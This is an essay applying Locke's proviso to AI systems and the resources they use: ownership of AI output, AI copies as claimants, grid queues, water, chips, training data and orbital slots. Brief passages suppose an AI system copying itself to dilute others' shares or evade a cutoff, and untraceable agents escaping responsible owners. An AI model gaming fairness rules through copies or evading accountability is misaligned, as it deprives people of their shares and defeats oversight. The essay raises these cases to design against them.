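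Fast appropriation also leaves others less time to protect themselves. The Labrador clans could see that animals were becoming scarcer and had time to divide the land before the animals were gone. If an agent took everything in a year, people might not agree on rules until there was nothing left to divide, and they would then have to take resources back from their owner.

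## Artificial agents as owners and as people to be left enough

Applying any version of the proviso requires knowing who has taken a resource and who else has a claim to be left some. Both are unclear when an artificial agent takes the resource. Suppose a company's AI system mines metal from an unowned asteroid. The metal might belong to the company, to the firm that built the system, to the system itself or to nobody. If the system copies itself, it is also unclear whether each copy has its own claim to be left some.

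### Who acquires what an AI system takes

Many people regard an AI system as a tool, and on that view the metal would belong to whoever uses or made the system. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Cody Maynard, an Oklahoma lawmaker, who thinks AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". Treating AI as a tool fits Locke's view that the turf a servant cuts and the grass a horse bites belong to the master.

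Labour-mixing does not settle whether an agent's user or its maker is the master. Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, argues that as people tailor AI tools to their own values and goals, the tools become products of the users' labour and therefore their property. Li (2019), in *Data Ownership, Fraud and the Tainted AI*, starts from the "workmanship ideal", on which people own what they make by applying their abilities to justly acquired resources. This favours the developer. Writing about copyright, *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) argues that a user's labour gives her a claim only to her prompts and any later changes she makes. By that standard, the labour of a manager who types "mine the asteroid" gives her a claim only to that instruction.

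The case for treating AI as a tool is stronger if it relies on a person's ownership of the tool rather than their labor. A man whose horse grazes on a common gets the grass because he owns the horse, however little work he does himself. But a flaw in someone's title to an AI system may carry over to whatever the system takes. Li argues that developers obtain people's data by fraud, which taints their ownership of the systems they train on it. The taint probably affects what a system takes less than it affects the system itself, since a miner who digs up unowned ore with a stolen pick owes the pick's owner something, but not all the ore.

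The system itself could acquire the metal if all that matters is who did the work. Alabbar and Block (2026), in *Some General Remarks on Private Property*, begin with a rough definition on which a human being comes to own an object by being the first to use it sufficiently. They admit that the words "human being" are arbitrary. Without them, a machine that is first to mine an asteroid seems to qualify. But Locke's labourer acquires things because he already owns his labour, and Alabbar and Block point out that he cannot have come to own that labour by mixing labour with it. Most Lockeans hold that he owns his labour because he owns himself.

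Making something is not always enough to own it, since parents make children without owning them. One natural explanation is that children will be able to direct their own lives. An AI system with that ability would have a similar claim to own itself. Its maker's title would then lapse, and so would the claim to its labour that she bases on that title.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could be a person even if it felt nothing. Following John Rawls, they hold that a person must have the capacities for a sense of justice and for forming and pursuing a conception of a good life. They think no current system has both. Their test is for personhood, not self-ownership, but a system that failed it would be a poor candidate for owning itself.

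If the system cannot own anything and no human labour reaches the metal, the metal stays unowned. According to Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen similarly thinks that nobody owns AI agents created by other AI agents without human instruction. Anyone would then be permitted to carry the metal away, but the system's machines may block them. Control without ownership can leave others with as little as ownership would, which supports Steiner and Vallentyne's view that a proviso should limit use as well as appropriation.

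### Accession and first possession

Fagan thinks two old rules of property law can assign an owner to almost any AI system. Accession gives a new thing to the owner of something prominently connected to it, so a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. First possession gives an unowned thing to whoever first takes control of it, as when a hunter captures a wild animal.

In Fagan's main example, a company called Parent builds a system called Orphan to search patent records for gaps between existing inventions, and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan sets up a new company that sells medical software based on its discoveries. Fagan would give all of this to Parent. When two people's goods become inseparably mixed, the law favours whoever supplied the more valuable part, and he thinks creating Orphan was worth more than anything Orphan did afterwards. He concedes that other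 standards favour Orphan. David Hume, for example, thought one part of a compound might outrank another because its existence is more "separate and independent". Fagan chooses between these standards by asking which produces more welfare, and he favours Parent because it would invest less in systems like Orphan if it could not keep what they produced.

That incentive matters less when nobody can trace a system to its creator, who may have lost it by accident or hidden it to escape tax and liability. If the system runs on a firm's private server, Fagan would give it to the firm by accession. If it runs on a large cloud service, he would give it to the first party to decrypt it and take control. He suggests bounties where capturing a system costs more than the system is worth.

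These rules decide who owns an AI system and its output, but not how much the system may take from nature. Fagan opposes splitting the output because full ownership encourages investment, while a split only divides the same total value. This argument is reasonable for software that would not exist without Parent, but weaker for an asteroid that was already there. Suppose a lost system had gathered most of the sun's energy, and first possession gave its collectors to whoever captured it. The first person to break its encryption would own them all, even though breaking encryption does nothing to leave enough for others.

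### What the law lets AI systems own

AI agents cannot legally hold assets today, as Pearson notes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have also passed laws denying AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds Tennessee to the list, though The Regulatory Review described a bill there as still pending in June 2026.

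The Ohio General Assembly also had a bill pending then, *H. B. No. 469*, that would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from becoming legal persons. According to Strohacker (2025) in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, it would forbid them to own property, marry or lead a business, among other things. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a commentary, quotes a clause that would assign an AI system's assets to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation".

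Those may be three different people, and which of them counts as the owner affects how the proviso applies. Suppose a million people use the same AI model to claim one small asteroid each. If the claims belong to the users, each user holds one asteroid. If they belong to the developer, it holds a million and, under the equal-share proviso, probably owes compensation for most of them.

Business law may already allow an AI system to control a company. Fagan explains that a corporation's directors must be human, but the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could form a limited liability company, put an AI system in charge of it and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. A model American statute dissolves such a company after 90 days, though Fagan notes that this rule may not be mandatory. Pearson describes Bayern's argument as contested.

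In 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but identifiable humans own. The A-corp would hold property in its own name, and a secure digital certificate would have to accompany everything it did.

Pearson asks whether the law should allow, or even require, agents that nobody can trace to a responsible human to hold assets, though only as a thought experiment and not as a recommendation. Banks take fewer risks when their own capital is at stake, and an agent with something to lose might also be more careful. This would work only if the agent persisted over time, valued money and faced courts that could seize its assets.

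Pearson's discussion also matters for any version of the proviso that lets an agent compensate others for what it takes. Fines and damages deter people only up to the value of what they have to lose, and an agent that owns nothing cannot compensate anyone. But Pearson worries that the agents that most want money would end up with most of it. Requiring every agent to hold capital would give even an agent with modest goals a reason to start acquiring things.

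### The owner behind the tool

The proviso concerns what remains for other people, and that does not depend on whether a company took the asteroids through a machine or an independent agent took them for itself. A company therefore cannot excuse itself by arguing that its AI system did the taking and that a tool has no duties, just as a man cannot excuse himself when his horse strips a common bare.

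The company has no right to keep others away from the metal unless it claims to own it, and if it does, the proviso limits its title.

All of this holds whether or not an AI system could be an owner. If the system did own the metal, the proviso would limit its title in the same way, and the company could not get a better title by buying the metal from it.

### Animals and AI systems as claimants

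Everyone agrees that the "others" in Locke's phrase include human beings, but whether they include anyone else depends partly on what the proviso protects. If it protects welfare, and welfare requires feeling, then many animals can be made worse off but an AI system that feels nothing cannot. If it protects freedom from subjection, as van der Vossen proposes, it may instead include some AI systems and exclude many animals, because an AI system with its own projects could depend on owners to acquire property, whereas a deer does not try to acquire any.

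Locke counted animals among the resources. In a passage Alabbar and Block quote, he says the earth and "all inferior creatures" are common to all men. Rawls also left animals outside the scope of justice, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite philosophers who disagree. Christine Korsgaard argues that we should treat all sentient animals as ends in themselves, and Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka defend a political standing for animals that differs from ours. If animals do have claims under the proviso, it restricts ordinary farming far more than collecting sunlight in empty space, since a farmer who drains a marsh may leave plenty of land for other farmers but nowhere for the frogs to live.

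Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think artificial persons would have valid claims of their own, but not necessarily the same ones as humans. An artificial person would need computing power and electricity instead of food and shelter. A share of farmland might be useful to it only as something to sell, and a share of computing power might be worth more to it than to any human.

### Copying, scarcity and fair cooperation

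Rawls thought people need principles of justice because they have roughly similar powers, so that nobody can dominate the rest, and because resources are moderately scarce. If resources were unlimited, people would not need to cooperate, and if they were far too scarce, cooperation would break down. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that these conditions would hold between humans and artificial persons. An artificial person could easily split into copies, merge them again, restore itself from a backup and survive indefinitely. Only the available computing power would limit the number of copies. It would draw on some of the same resources as humans but might not need their cooperation, and here Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in a city. An artificial person could therefore be capable of cooperating fairly but have no self-interested reason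 to do so.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar infer that people will probably need new principles of justice, based on deeper convictions about fairness that still hold. They leave open whether humans and artificial persons should share a constitution or live as separate peoples.

The Lockean proviso applies before any scheme of cooperation exists, so an artificial agent that needs nothing from its neighbours must still leave them enough. Copying artificial agents creates a different difficulty, because no supply stays plentiful for long if their population can grow in an afternoon until it uses all the available electricity.

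Copies also make it harder to tell how much one party has taken. Arbel and colleagues illustrate a related problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and may give Betty all her money before a court can seize it. Arbel and colleagues would treat the selfish twins as two agents and the devoted twins as one.

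An AI system could get around the proviso by taking one asteroid in its own name and leaving the rest to copies that share its goals, so that nothing is left for anyone else. Anyone applying the proviso should count the holdings of the system and its copies together, as Nozick does with owners who act in concert.

### Ten humans and 990 copies

Suppose ten humans and one artificial person have equal claims to an unowned resource. Under the equal-share proviso, each may take 1/11 of it, or about 9.1 percent, so the humans together may take 90.9 percent. The artificial person then copies itself until there are 990 of it. If each one counts as a claimant, each of the 1,000 claimants may take 0.1 percent, and the ten humans together may take only 1 percent, even though nobody has stolen from them or attacked them.

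Other readings of the proviso have the same weakness. Under the sufficiency proviso, humans might have to give up resources until every copy had enough, and there might not be enough for everyone. If all the claimants jointly owned the resource and decided by majority vote, the copies could award themselves all of it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise a similar problem for "one person, one vote", because it may be unclear how many persons make up a system that can copy and merge itself.

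If the AI system is only a tool, neither it nor its copies have claims, so the problem does not arise. If it is a person, there are at least three possible remedies.

People could count lineages, so that all copies of one original share a single claim. The humans would keep 90.9 percent of the resource, and each of the 990 copies would get 1/10,890. This seems fair while the copies share all their goals, but less fair once their goals diverge. Each copy would then have 1/990 of what a human has, just because of its origin. Few people would accept a rule that gave a large family one share because its members had a common ancestor. It is also unclear how many shares a merger of two lineages should get, and an agent could avoid the rule by building new systems from scratch.

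People could instead fix everyone's share on a certain date, which is simpler because nobody has to trace which system came from which. But a human born the next day would get nothing, although most theorists think the proviso protects later generations. An agent that knew the date in advance could also copy itself the day before.

The remaining option is to make whoever creates the copies provide for them, as Steiner and Vallentyne suggest for parents. On a lenient version, the creator only has to divide its own share with them. If the system copies itself, this gives the same numbers as counting lineages. But if one of the ten humans orders the copies, the resources come out of her share rather than the system's.

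A stricter version requires the creator to give each copy a full equal share. With even one copy, there would be twelve claimants, each entitled to 1/12. The original and its copy would together need 16.7 percent, but the original has only 9.1 percent, so it would have to buy the other 7.6 percent from the humans or provide something of equal value. To provide for all 990, it would need 99 percent. It could therefore copy itself only as fast as it could compensate the humans.

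| Rule | Humans' total after the copying | Who pays if one human orders the copies | What a human born later gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every copy | 1% | Everyone, through smaller shares | An equal share |
| Count lineages | 90.9% | The AI system and its copies | Part of the family's share, if the rule covers humans |
| Fix shares before the copying | 90.9% | Nobody has to, so the copies may get nothing | Nothing, unless someone gives it |
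| Creator divides its own share | 90.9% | The human who orders them | Part of the parents' shares |
| Creator provides full shares | 90.9%, or less if they sell some | The human who orders them | An equal share, from the parents first |

Requiring the creator to provide a full share for each new claimant seems best, because the same rule then applies to humans and machines, and the burden falls on whoever decides to add a claimant. The main difficulty arises when the creator has nothing left to give. When human parents cannot provide for a child, other people can help, because humans have few children and have them slowly. But an artificial person could spend its share, quickly make hundreds of copies with no resources, and leave everyone else to support them.

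To prevent this, the law could require creators to set resources aside before making copies. Pearson's suggestions for controlling untraceable agents could help enforce such a rule. Companies that sell computing power could refuse to run unregistered systems, but Pearson notes that agents with their own hardware could avoid these checks. If people discovered an untraceable copy that was a person, they would have no creator to charge and would have to decide whether to support it themselves.

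## Electricity, land, water, computing hardware and data on Earth

Every copy of an AI system needs chips, electricity, a building on land and usually water for cooling. On Earth, nearly all of these already have an owner. A company has to buy them, rent them or apply for them, so the proviso affects it mainly through the limit on purchases and the history of the titles it buys. The details vary between countries.

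| Input | Who holds it | How a new user gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid capacity | Network companies, under public regulation | By joining a queue |
| Land | Private owners and governments | By purchase or lease |
| Rivers and groundwater | Often the public, with private rights of use | By permit, or by buying an existing right |
| Chips and memory | The firms that make them | By purchase |
| Training data | Disputed: copyright covers much of it, but nobody owns facts or very old books | By copying or licence |
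| The air's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide | Nobody | By emitting, sometimes for a charge |

The air is the clearest case of an unowned resource. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects emissions associated with data centres to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2 percent of the electricity sector's total. No company claims to own the air it emits into, so the proviso would apply only if it limits use as well as ownership. An equal-share version would charge everyone who emits more than their share, and data centres would owe a small part of the total.

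### Electricity and the queue for it

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That was about 1.7 percent of world use, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) gives as 28,600 terawatt-hours. The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3 percent of world use.

These shares are small, but data centres cluster in places where the grid has little spare capacity. In Britain, projects waiting to draw power from the grid had contracts for 41 gigawatts in November 2024 and 125 gigawatts by June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. Data centres account for about 73 of those 125 gigawatts, while Britain's peak demand is 45. Walton (2026) reports in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection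 process* that Texas has a queue of 438 gigawatts, almost 90 percent of it for data centres.

Many of these projects will never be built, but they still delay the others. An industry witness told a British parliamentary committee in April 2026 that most operators wait roughly three to eight years for a connection, according to Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026). A developer in Harlow, north of London, said his next tranche of power was scheduled for 2037. Waits in some American regions reach seven years, which is one reason some companies want to put data centres in orbit.

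A place in the queue for a grid connection works much like an original appropriation, even though network companies own the wires. Whoever applies first pays very little for a claim that everyone behind must respect. Ofgem describes the place as an option to build with no obligation to do so. Land becomes far more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection, so a developer can hold several places, sell one site and abandon the rest. Consumers bear the cost, partly because network companies plan expensive upgrades for projects that are never built.

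Locke's rule against waste fits this case better than "enough and as good". Under that rule, anyone could take over fenced land if its owner left the grass to rot, and Ofgem proposes something similar for unused capacity. Developers would have to show at set stages that they have a credible customer, have ordered electrical equipment and can pay for the project, or they could lose their place. They would also have to put up security of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, or about £24 million to £71 million for a 100-megawatt data centre. They would get the security back once the site was connected and running, but forfeit it if they abandoned the project.

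The fee discourages hoarding, but it is not a rent, because a developer who goes ahead gets the whole deposit back and keeps the increase in the value of the land. The equal-share proviso would charge a rent for scarce capacity, which an auction could set. The British government is moving towards a third method. The UK Government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026) explains that "first-come, first-served" worked while there were few applicants. For power stations and storage, the rule is now "first ready and needed, first connected", and the government proposes to reserve some future capacity for users it considers strategically important, including certain AI data centres. These users could overtake others who applied earlier or would pay more.

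### Bringing one's own supply

A data centre that adds as much generating capacity as it uses comes close to leaving enough and as good for others. PJM Interconnection, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, proposed a rule based on this idea, which would have let it cut power to large users that had not brought matching generation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the powers of the states and appeared to discriminate between users (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

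A Lockean would reply that the discrimination is justified. A household that has drawn power for decades and a newcomer asking for a thousand times as much affect other people differently, and the proviso was always stricter on those who take when little is left. But this argument also favours whoever connected first, including the data centres that arrived a few years ago, when there was still spare capacity.

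American regulators have not settled the question. In June 2026, FERC ordered six grid operators to reform or justify their rules for connecting large electricity users, according to Industrial Info Resources' *FERC to RTOs*. The operators' answers included new "bring-your-own-capacity" rules and more flexible use of power when demand is high (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

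A data centre that generates its own electricity can also move the shortage elsewhere. The IEA calculates that a centre running on its own gas plant has to build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than its demand, so that its supply stays reliable. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025 and turbines are now scarce, so a company that takes no electricity from its neighbours may still delay a power station in another country.

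### Who loses when the price rises

Suppose a region's power stations can produce 1 million megawatt-hours a year and nobody can add to them for several years. Households and small firms use all of it at £50 a megawatt-hour. A data centre then opens that needs 300,000 megawatt-hours a year, and the price rises to £80 before households and small firms cut their use by that amount.

The existing users now pay £56 million instead of £50 million, for 30 percent less electricity. The higher price costs them £21 million on the electricity they still buy. If their demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, they also lose £4.5 million in value from the electricity they give up, for a total loss of £25.5 million. The power stations collect £30 million more for the same output. They could compensate every existing user in full and still be £4.5 million better off, but nothing in an ordinary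 market makes them do so.

Actual prices need not move this way. The IEA points out that where a region has spare supply, a steady new customer can lower the price by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more sales. Prices tend to rise where supply is tight. Data centres also take less time to build than power stations, and their developers often request larger connections than they first use, so a utility may build too little or too much. Regulators then decide how to divide the costs.

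Measured in resources, the price rise in the example leaves others less, since the other users end up with 30 percent less electricity. Nozick would probably say that it does not violate the proviso, because the power stations' owners were free to sell to someone else and nobody would have had mains electricity under common use. If every price rise were a violation, a family that moved to a crowded town and outbid someone for a flat would wrong that person.

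That answer is convincing for things people make, because high prices also fund the production of more of them, but it is weaker for things nobody made, such as land. When a data centre bids up the rent of land, the supply of land doesn't grow, so tenants pay more and landowners receive more without doing anything extra. The equal-share proviso would correct this without forbidding the purchase, because tenants would get a share of the higher rents.

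Money also cannot replace every loss. Angell (2019), in *Resource Rights*, distinguishes resources by what can replace them. A field kept purely for income can be replaced by any other source of the same income. A bottle of drinking water can be replaced by another bottle, but not by crude oil. Most liberal writers recognise special claims only to irreplaceable things, such as a sacred mountain. Angell argues that the same reasoning covers replaceable things, since a person's plans can depend just as heavily on having enough of something ordinary. On this view, a grower who has built her life around irrigated orchards has a claim to water, though not to any particular gallon, and other considerations may still outweigh her claim. If a large buyer raised the price beyond what she could afford, it could not answer her claim merely by pointing out that she had been free to bid.

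### Land and the history of titles

A company that buys a field from a farmer takes nothing out of common use. But its title can be no better than the farmer's, which depends on how the land first became private. In England, Parliament and landowners enclosed about 9 percent of all land between 1793 and 1815 alone, and many villagers lost the right to graze animals on it. Land values from 1500 to 1912 suggest that enclosure raised efficiency by at most 3 or 4 percent, far less than the tenfold gain Locke claimed. Locke was comparing farmland with wilderness, but English villagers had been farming their commons for centuries.

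If those enclosures violated the proviso, a data centre on former common land has a flawed title, but so do the houses and farms around it. The history therefore gives no special reason to charge an AI company. It supports a general remedy, such as Henry George's tax on ground rent, more than a search for the heirs of particular commoners. Such a tax would capture the jump in land value when a site gets its grid connection, but it would exempt the data centre itself. Ofgem assumes that a data centre costs £9.5 million per megawatt, so a 100-megawatt centre would cost £950 million, much of it for buildings and machines.

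### Water that people leave in the river

Water law in the western United States grew out of a practice much like original appropriation. The first person to divert water from a river and put it to beneficial use, such as irrigation, acquired a right to keep taking that amount. In a drought, the holder of the oldest right took a full share before the next holder took anything. A holder who stopped using the water could lose the right.

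This system gave people a reason to take water they did not need. It also offered no right to keep water in the river for fish or anglers, because those uses involve no diversion. States later changed their rules. Colorado began to recognise rights to water left in the stream in 1973, and a 1987 Oregon law let people buy or lease existing rights and use them to keep water in the river. Water rights, which Van der Vossen discusses in *Property, the environment and the Lockean proviso*, show that leaving a resource in place can be a recognised use.

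Because of the change, a data centre operator seeking cooling water cannot assume that the water still flowing past is being wasted. Evaporative cooling also returns only part of the water, so users downstream get less than they would if a factory withdrew the same amount and returned it. Under a system like this, Matthew Kramer's neighbour, who wanted all the rhinoceroses left alive, could protect them by acquiring the right to leave them alone.

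But if leaving something in place always counted as using it, a company could claim a whole river for conservation, keep rivals away and sell the water when the price rose. Colorado avoids this by letting only a state board hold new rights to leave water in a river. Another safeguard might be to let private parties hold these rights only if they give up the power to convert them back to ordinary use.

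### Chips

Chips raise the fewest difficulties for a right-libertarian because factories make them. Buying up the supply is like buying the medical researcher's entire stock of the drug he made, which Nozick allowed. Even so, the IEA expects high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors rely on, to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. Five technology companies now invest more each year than the whole world does in oil and gas production.

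A university laboratory that cannot get memory chips has lost the chance to buy something, but it has not lost the use of anything unowned. It may later benefit from factories that the large buyers' money pays for. Nozick's limit on purchases would apply to raw materials, if a buyer controlled so much of some mineral that nobody else could make chips. Van der Vossen's test could apply even if no firm had cornered a mineral. If people needed computing power to earn a living and only a few firms could supply it, those firms would determine who could acquire property.

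### Training data and Paine's ground rent

Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the uncultivated earth was the common property of the human race. A farmer owned the improvements he made, but since nobody could separate these from the soil, every landowner owed the community a ground rent. Paine proposed to collect this rent through a 10 percent tax on inherited property and use it to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50.

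Some critics of the AI industry extend this argument from land to thinking. People develop their skills within a shared culture, and until now they could earn a living from them. If AI systems do the same work for less than a person needs to live on, workers lose that opportunity much as villagers lost their pasture. These critics conclude that AI companies are enclosing a commons and owe rent for it. Because the lost opportunity is hard to price, they propose taxing the amount of data used to train a model and paying out the proceeds as a basic income. Timcke, in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, similarly objects that AI models draw on collective work while a few firms own the infrastructure and charge for access.

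The usual reply is that copying leaves the original in place, so it is closer to Locke's example of drinking from a river than to enclosing land. Sheep that graze a pasture bare leave nothing for the next flock, but a company that trains a model on an encyclopedia leaves every page intact for rivals to train on.

This reply is right about the data, but the critics' main complaint is about lost earnings. Nozick would treat those like customers lost to a competitor, a loss his proviso does not count. That is reasonable while displaced workers can find other work. If they cannot, their situation might fail Paine's test, that nobody should be worse off than if they had been born before civilisation began. But part of the reason would be that other people own the land, so an unemployed translator cannot live off it as a forager could. The argument is therefore a better case for a larger ground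 rent than for a new rent on data.

A tax on data would also match the harm poorly. The tax on two models that replaced the same number of translators could differ greatly because one had trained on half as much text. Text that anyone can copy lacks the scarcity that raises ground rent on good sites.

Data can become scarce when somebody restricts access. Reddit and Twitter have both limited data mining on their sites, and a company that copied them earlier still has what latecomers can no longer get. The early copier did not shut anyone out, so the latecomers' complaint is against the sites. An exclusive licence is different because the AI company pays a site to keep rivals away from material they used to be free to read and copy.

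## Sunlight, orbits and minerals in space

On Earth, an AI company has to buy most of what it needs, but almost nothing beyond Earth has an owner. The largest unowned resource is sunlight. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, most of which leaves the solar system unused. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of this output, which is still nearly 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses.

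A company whose solar collectors supplied a thousand times humanity's present energy use would catch about one part in 20 billion of the Sun's output. Judged by quantity alone, this would harm others no more than Locke's man does by drinking from the river.

### Plenty in total, few good places

Good places to collect sunlight are much scarcer than sunlight itself. Most satellites near Earth pass through its shadow on every orbit, which is a problem for computers that run all day. A sun-synchronous orbit can avoid most of the shadow. It passes close to the poles, and its plane turns by about one degree a day, so it keeps the same angle to the Sun as Earth moves round. A satellite can therefore follow the line between day and night and stay in sunlight for nearly the whole year. Only two orbital planes at each altitude allow this, one in which satellites cross the equator northwards at dawn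 and one in which they do so at dusk.

Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the ground, must share a single ring 35,786 kilometres above the equator. They interfere with each other if they are too close together and use the same frequencies.

On the Moon, a few peaks near the poles get sunlight almost all the time, and some craters beside them hold ice that sunlight never reaches. The astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues estimated in 2016 that the best-lit peaks cover about one square kilometre of the Moon's 38 million. They pointed out that someone could put a delicate solar telescope on a peak and ask everyone else to stay away to avoid disturbing it. This would keep others off the peak without any claim to own it. Metal in the asteroid belt is also concentrated, with about 60 percent in the four largest bodies, according to Elvis and Milligan (2019) in *How much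 of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*

A first mover that took only the best sites would leave nearly the whole solar system untouched, so latecomers would have "enough" but not "as good". This loss would count under the equal-share proviso, which measures shares by value, but not under a rule that measured them by area or volume.

### What space law permits

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves space free for all states to explore and use. It bans "national appropriation" of space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by claims of sovereignty, by use or occupation, "or by any other means". States must also authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so most lawyers think a company cannot avoid the ban by claiming an asteroid in its own name.

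The treaty does not settle whether a miner may keep what it digs up. A 2015 American law gives US citizens and companies the right to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" the space resources they obtain, and disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Locke described much the same arrangement when he wrote that a fisherman owns what he catches in the ocean, "that great and still remaining Common of Mankind". Unlike fish, however, asteroids do not replenish themselves. A company that digs up a whole asteroid owns all of its material without ever having claimed the asteroid, and none of these laws caps how much one company may extract.

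The Artemis Accords are non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020 and more than 50 countries have now joined. They take the American view that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. They also allow an operator to announce a safety zone around its equipment, covering the area where other people's activity could cause harmful interference. Others should notify the operator and coordinate with it before they enter. A zone should be no larger than the operation reasonably needs and should end when the operation does. This protects a working mine without giving anyone title to the ground. But the zone around a mine that ran for a century would last just as long, and on a small peak it might cover everything worth having.

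The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes furthest towards a proviso. It makes the Moon and other bodies in the solar system the "common heritage of mankind" and forbids anyone to own their resources in place. Its members promise to set up an international regime when mining is about to become feasible. The regime must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for those who contributed to the work. This combines joint ownership with something like equal shares. Fewer than twenty states have joined, and the United States, Russia and China have not.

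A working group of the UN's space committee is trying to find rules that both camps could accept. Its chairs circulated draft principles in 2025. The group's mandate runs until 2027, and it will produce recommendations. Even a binding treaty would apply to an artificial agent only through a state responsible for it, and an untraceable agent might have no such state.

### First to file

The rules for the radio frequencies that satellites need are older and stricter. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates frequencies and the orbits that go with them. Its constitution describes both as "limited natural resources" to which countries should have equitable access.

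In practice, priority depends mostly on filing date. A government files an operator's plans with the ITU, and anyone who files later has to coordinate with those who filed earlier. To stop operators from reserving places they don't use, the rules give them seven years to start operating. Since 2019, a large constellation must also have 10 percent of its satellites in orbit two years after that deadline, half after five years and all of them after seven, or its filing is reduced to match what it has launched.

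For some frequencies, governments have reserved capacity in the geostationary ring for every country, including those with no satellites. Developing countries pressed for this because they expected the best positions to be gone before they could afford to use them. This arrangement is probably the closest thing to an equal-share proviso now operating in space, although each country gets the same basic allotment whatever its population.

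The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites. It usually considers constellations in processing rounds, in which companies that apply during the same period share the frequencies. According to SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), the FCC uses these rounds because licensing purely on a first-come, first-served basis might unreasonably limit later entry. Operators must also post a bond and meet launch deadlines.

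The deadlines are hard to meet. Amazon had to launch half of its 3,232 satellites by 30 July 2026. Via Satellite (2026) reported that in March the company had 212 in orbit and had asked the FCC for a waiver.

### A million data centres in orbit

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres, at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company described this as a first step towards a civilisation that can use all of the Sun's power. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive the processing round, the launch deadlines and the bond.

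Amazon Leo (2026), Amazon's satellite business, urged the FCC to reject the application. It suspected SpaceX of trying to "stake a priority claim" over orbits it did not intend to fill. The world launched 4,526 satellites in 2025, and at that rate launching a million would take more than 220 years. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would also have to replace 200,000 a year. Amazon Leo pointed out that SpaceX had told the FCC, ten days before applying, that bonds should be large enough to deter speculative applications.

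This complaint resembles the one about unused places in Britain's grid queue, and it appeals to Locke's rule against waste. Amazon Leo's other complaint is closer to Locke's condition that "enough and as good" be left for others. It argued that if SpaceX did launch a million satellites, every later operator would have to plan around them, and SpaceX would become the "gatekeeper to space". Amazon Leo was particularly worried about sun-synchronous orbits, which are also useful for disaster response and national security.

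SpaceX replied that it wanted no exclusive rights to any orbit or frequency. It calculated that its system would occupy 0.005 percent of the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometres between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometres, and said this left room for several competing systems of the same size. It added that Amazon had itself asked the FCC to keep SpaceX's satellites below the altitudes Amazon used.

The figure of 0.005 percent is correct but not very informative. SpaceX got it by drawing a tube one kilometre wide around each orbital plane and adding up the volumes. In the sample layout it gave the FCC, half of the satellites are in sun-synchronous planes, in two altitude bands at about 707–744 and 967–1,002 kilometres. Each of these planes holds more than 11,000 satellites, spaced about four kilometres apart. The two bands cover nearly 5 percent of the altitudes in the range, roughly a thousand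 times the share SpaceX calculated by volume.

There would then be room by altitude for about twenty such systems, so SpaceX may be right that it leaves "enough". Whether it leaves "as good" depends on how much worse the other altitudes are. Lower satellites meet more air and need more fuel to stay up. At higher altitudes, electronics receive more radiation, and a dead satellite can stay in orbit for centuries. Amazon Leo notes that even if 99 percent of the satellites were disposed of safely, 10,000 would not be, and these would get in everyone's way.

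The FCC approved the system, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, the licence covers altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres and lasts 15 years from when the first satellite begins operating. SpaceX may use radio only for backup and emergencies, and has no protection from interference by other operators. In Hohfeldian terms, it has a liberty to use the orbits but no claim to keep others out. A proviso would therefore barely constrain Starmind unless it limited use as well as ownership.

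The FCC did impose deadlines, and they follow the ITU's pattern:

| Deadline | Satellites SpaceX must have deployed |
|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 |
| November 2035 | 100,000 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 |
| November 2040 | The rest |

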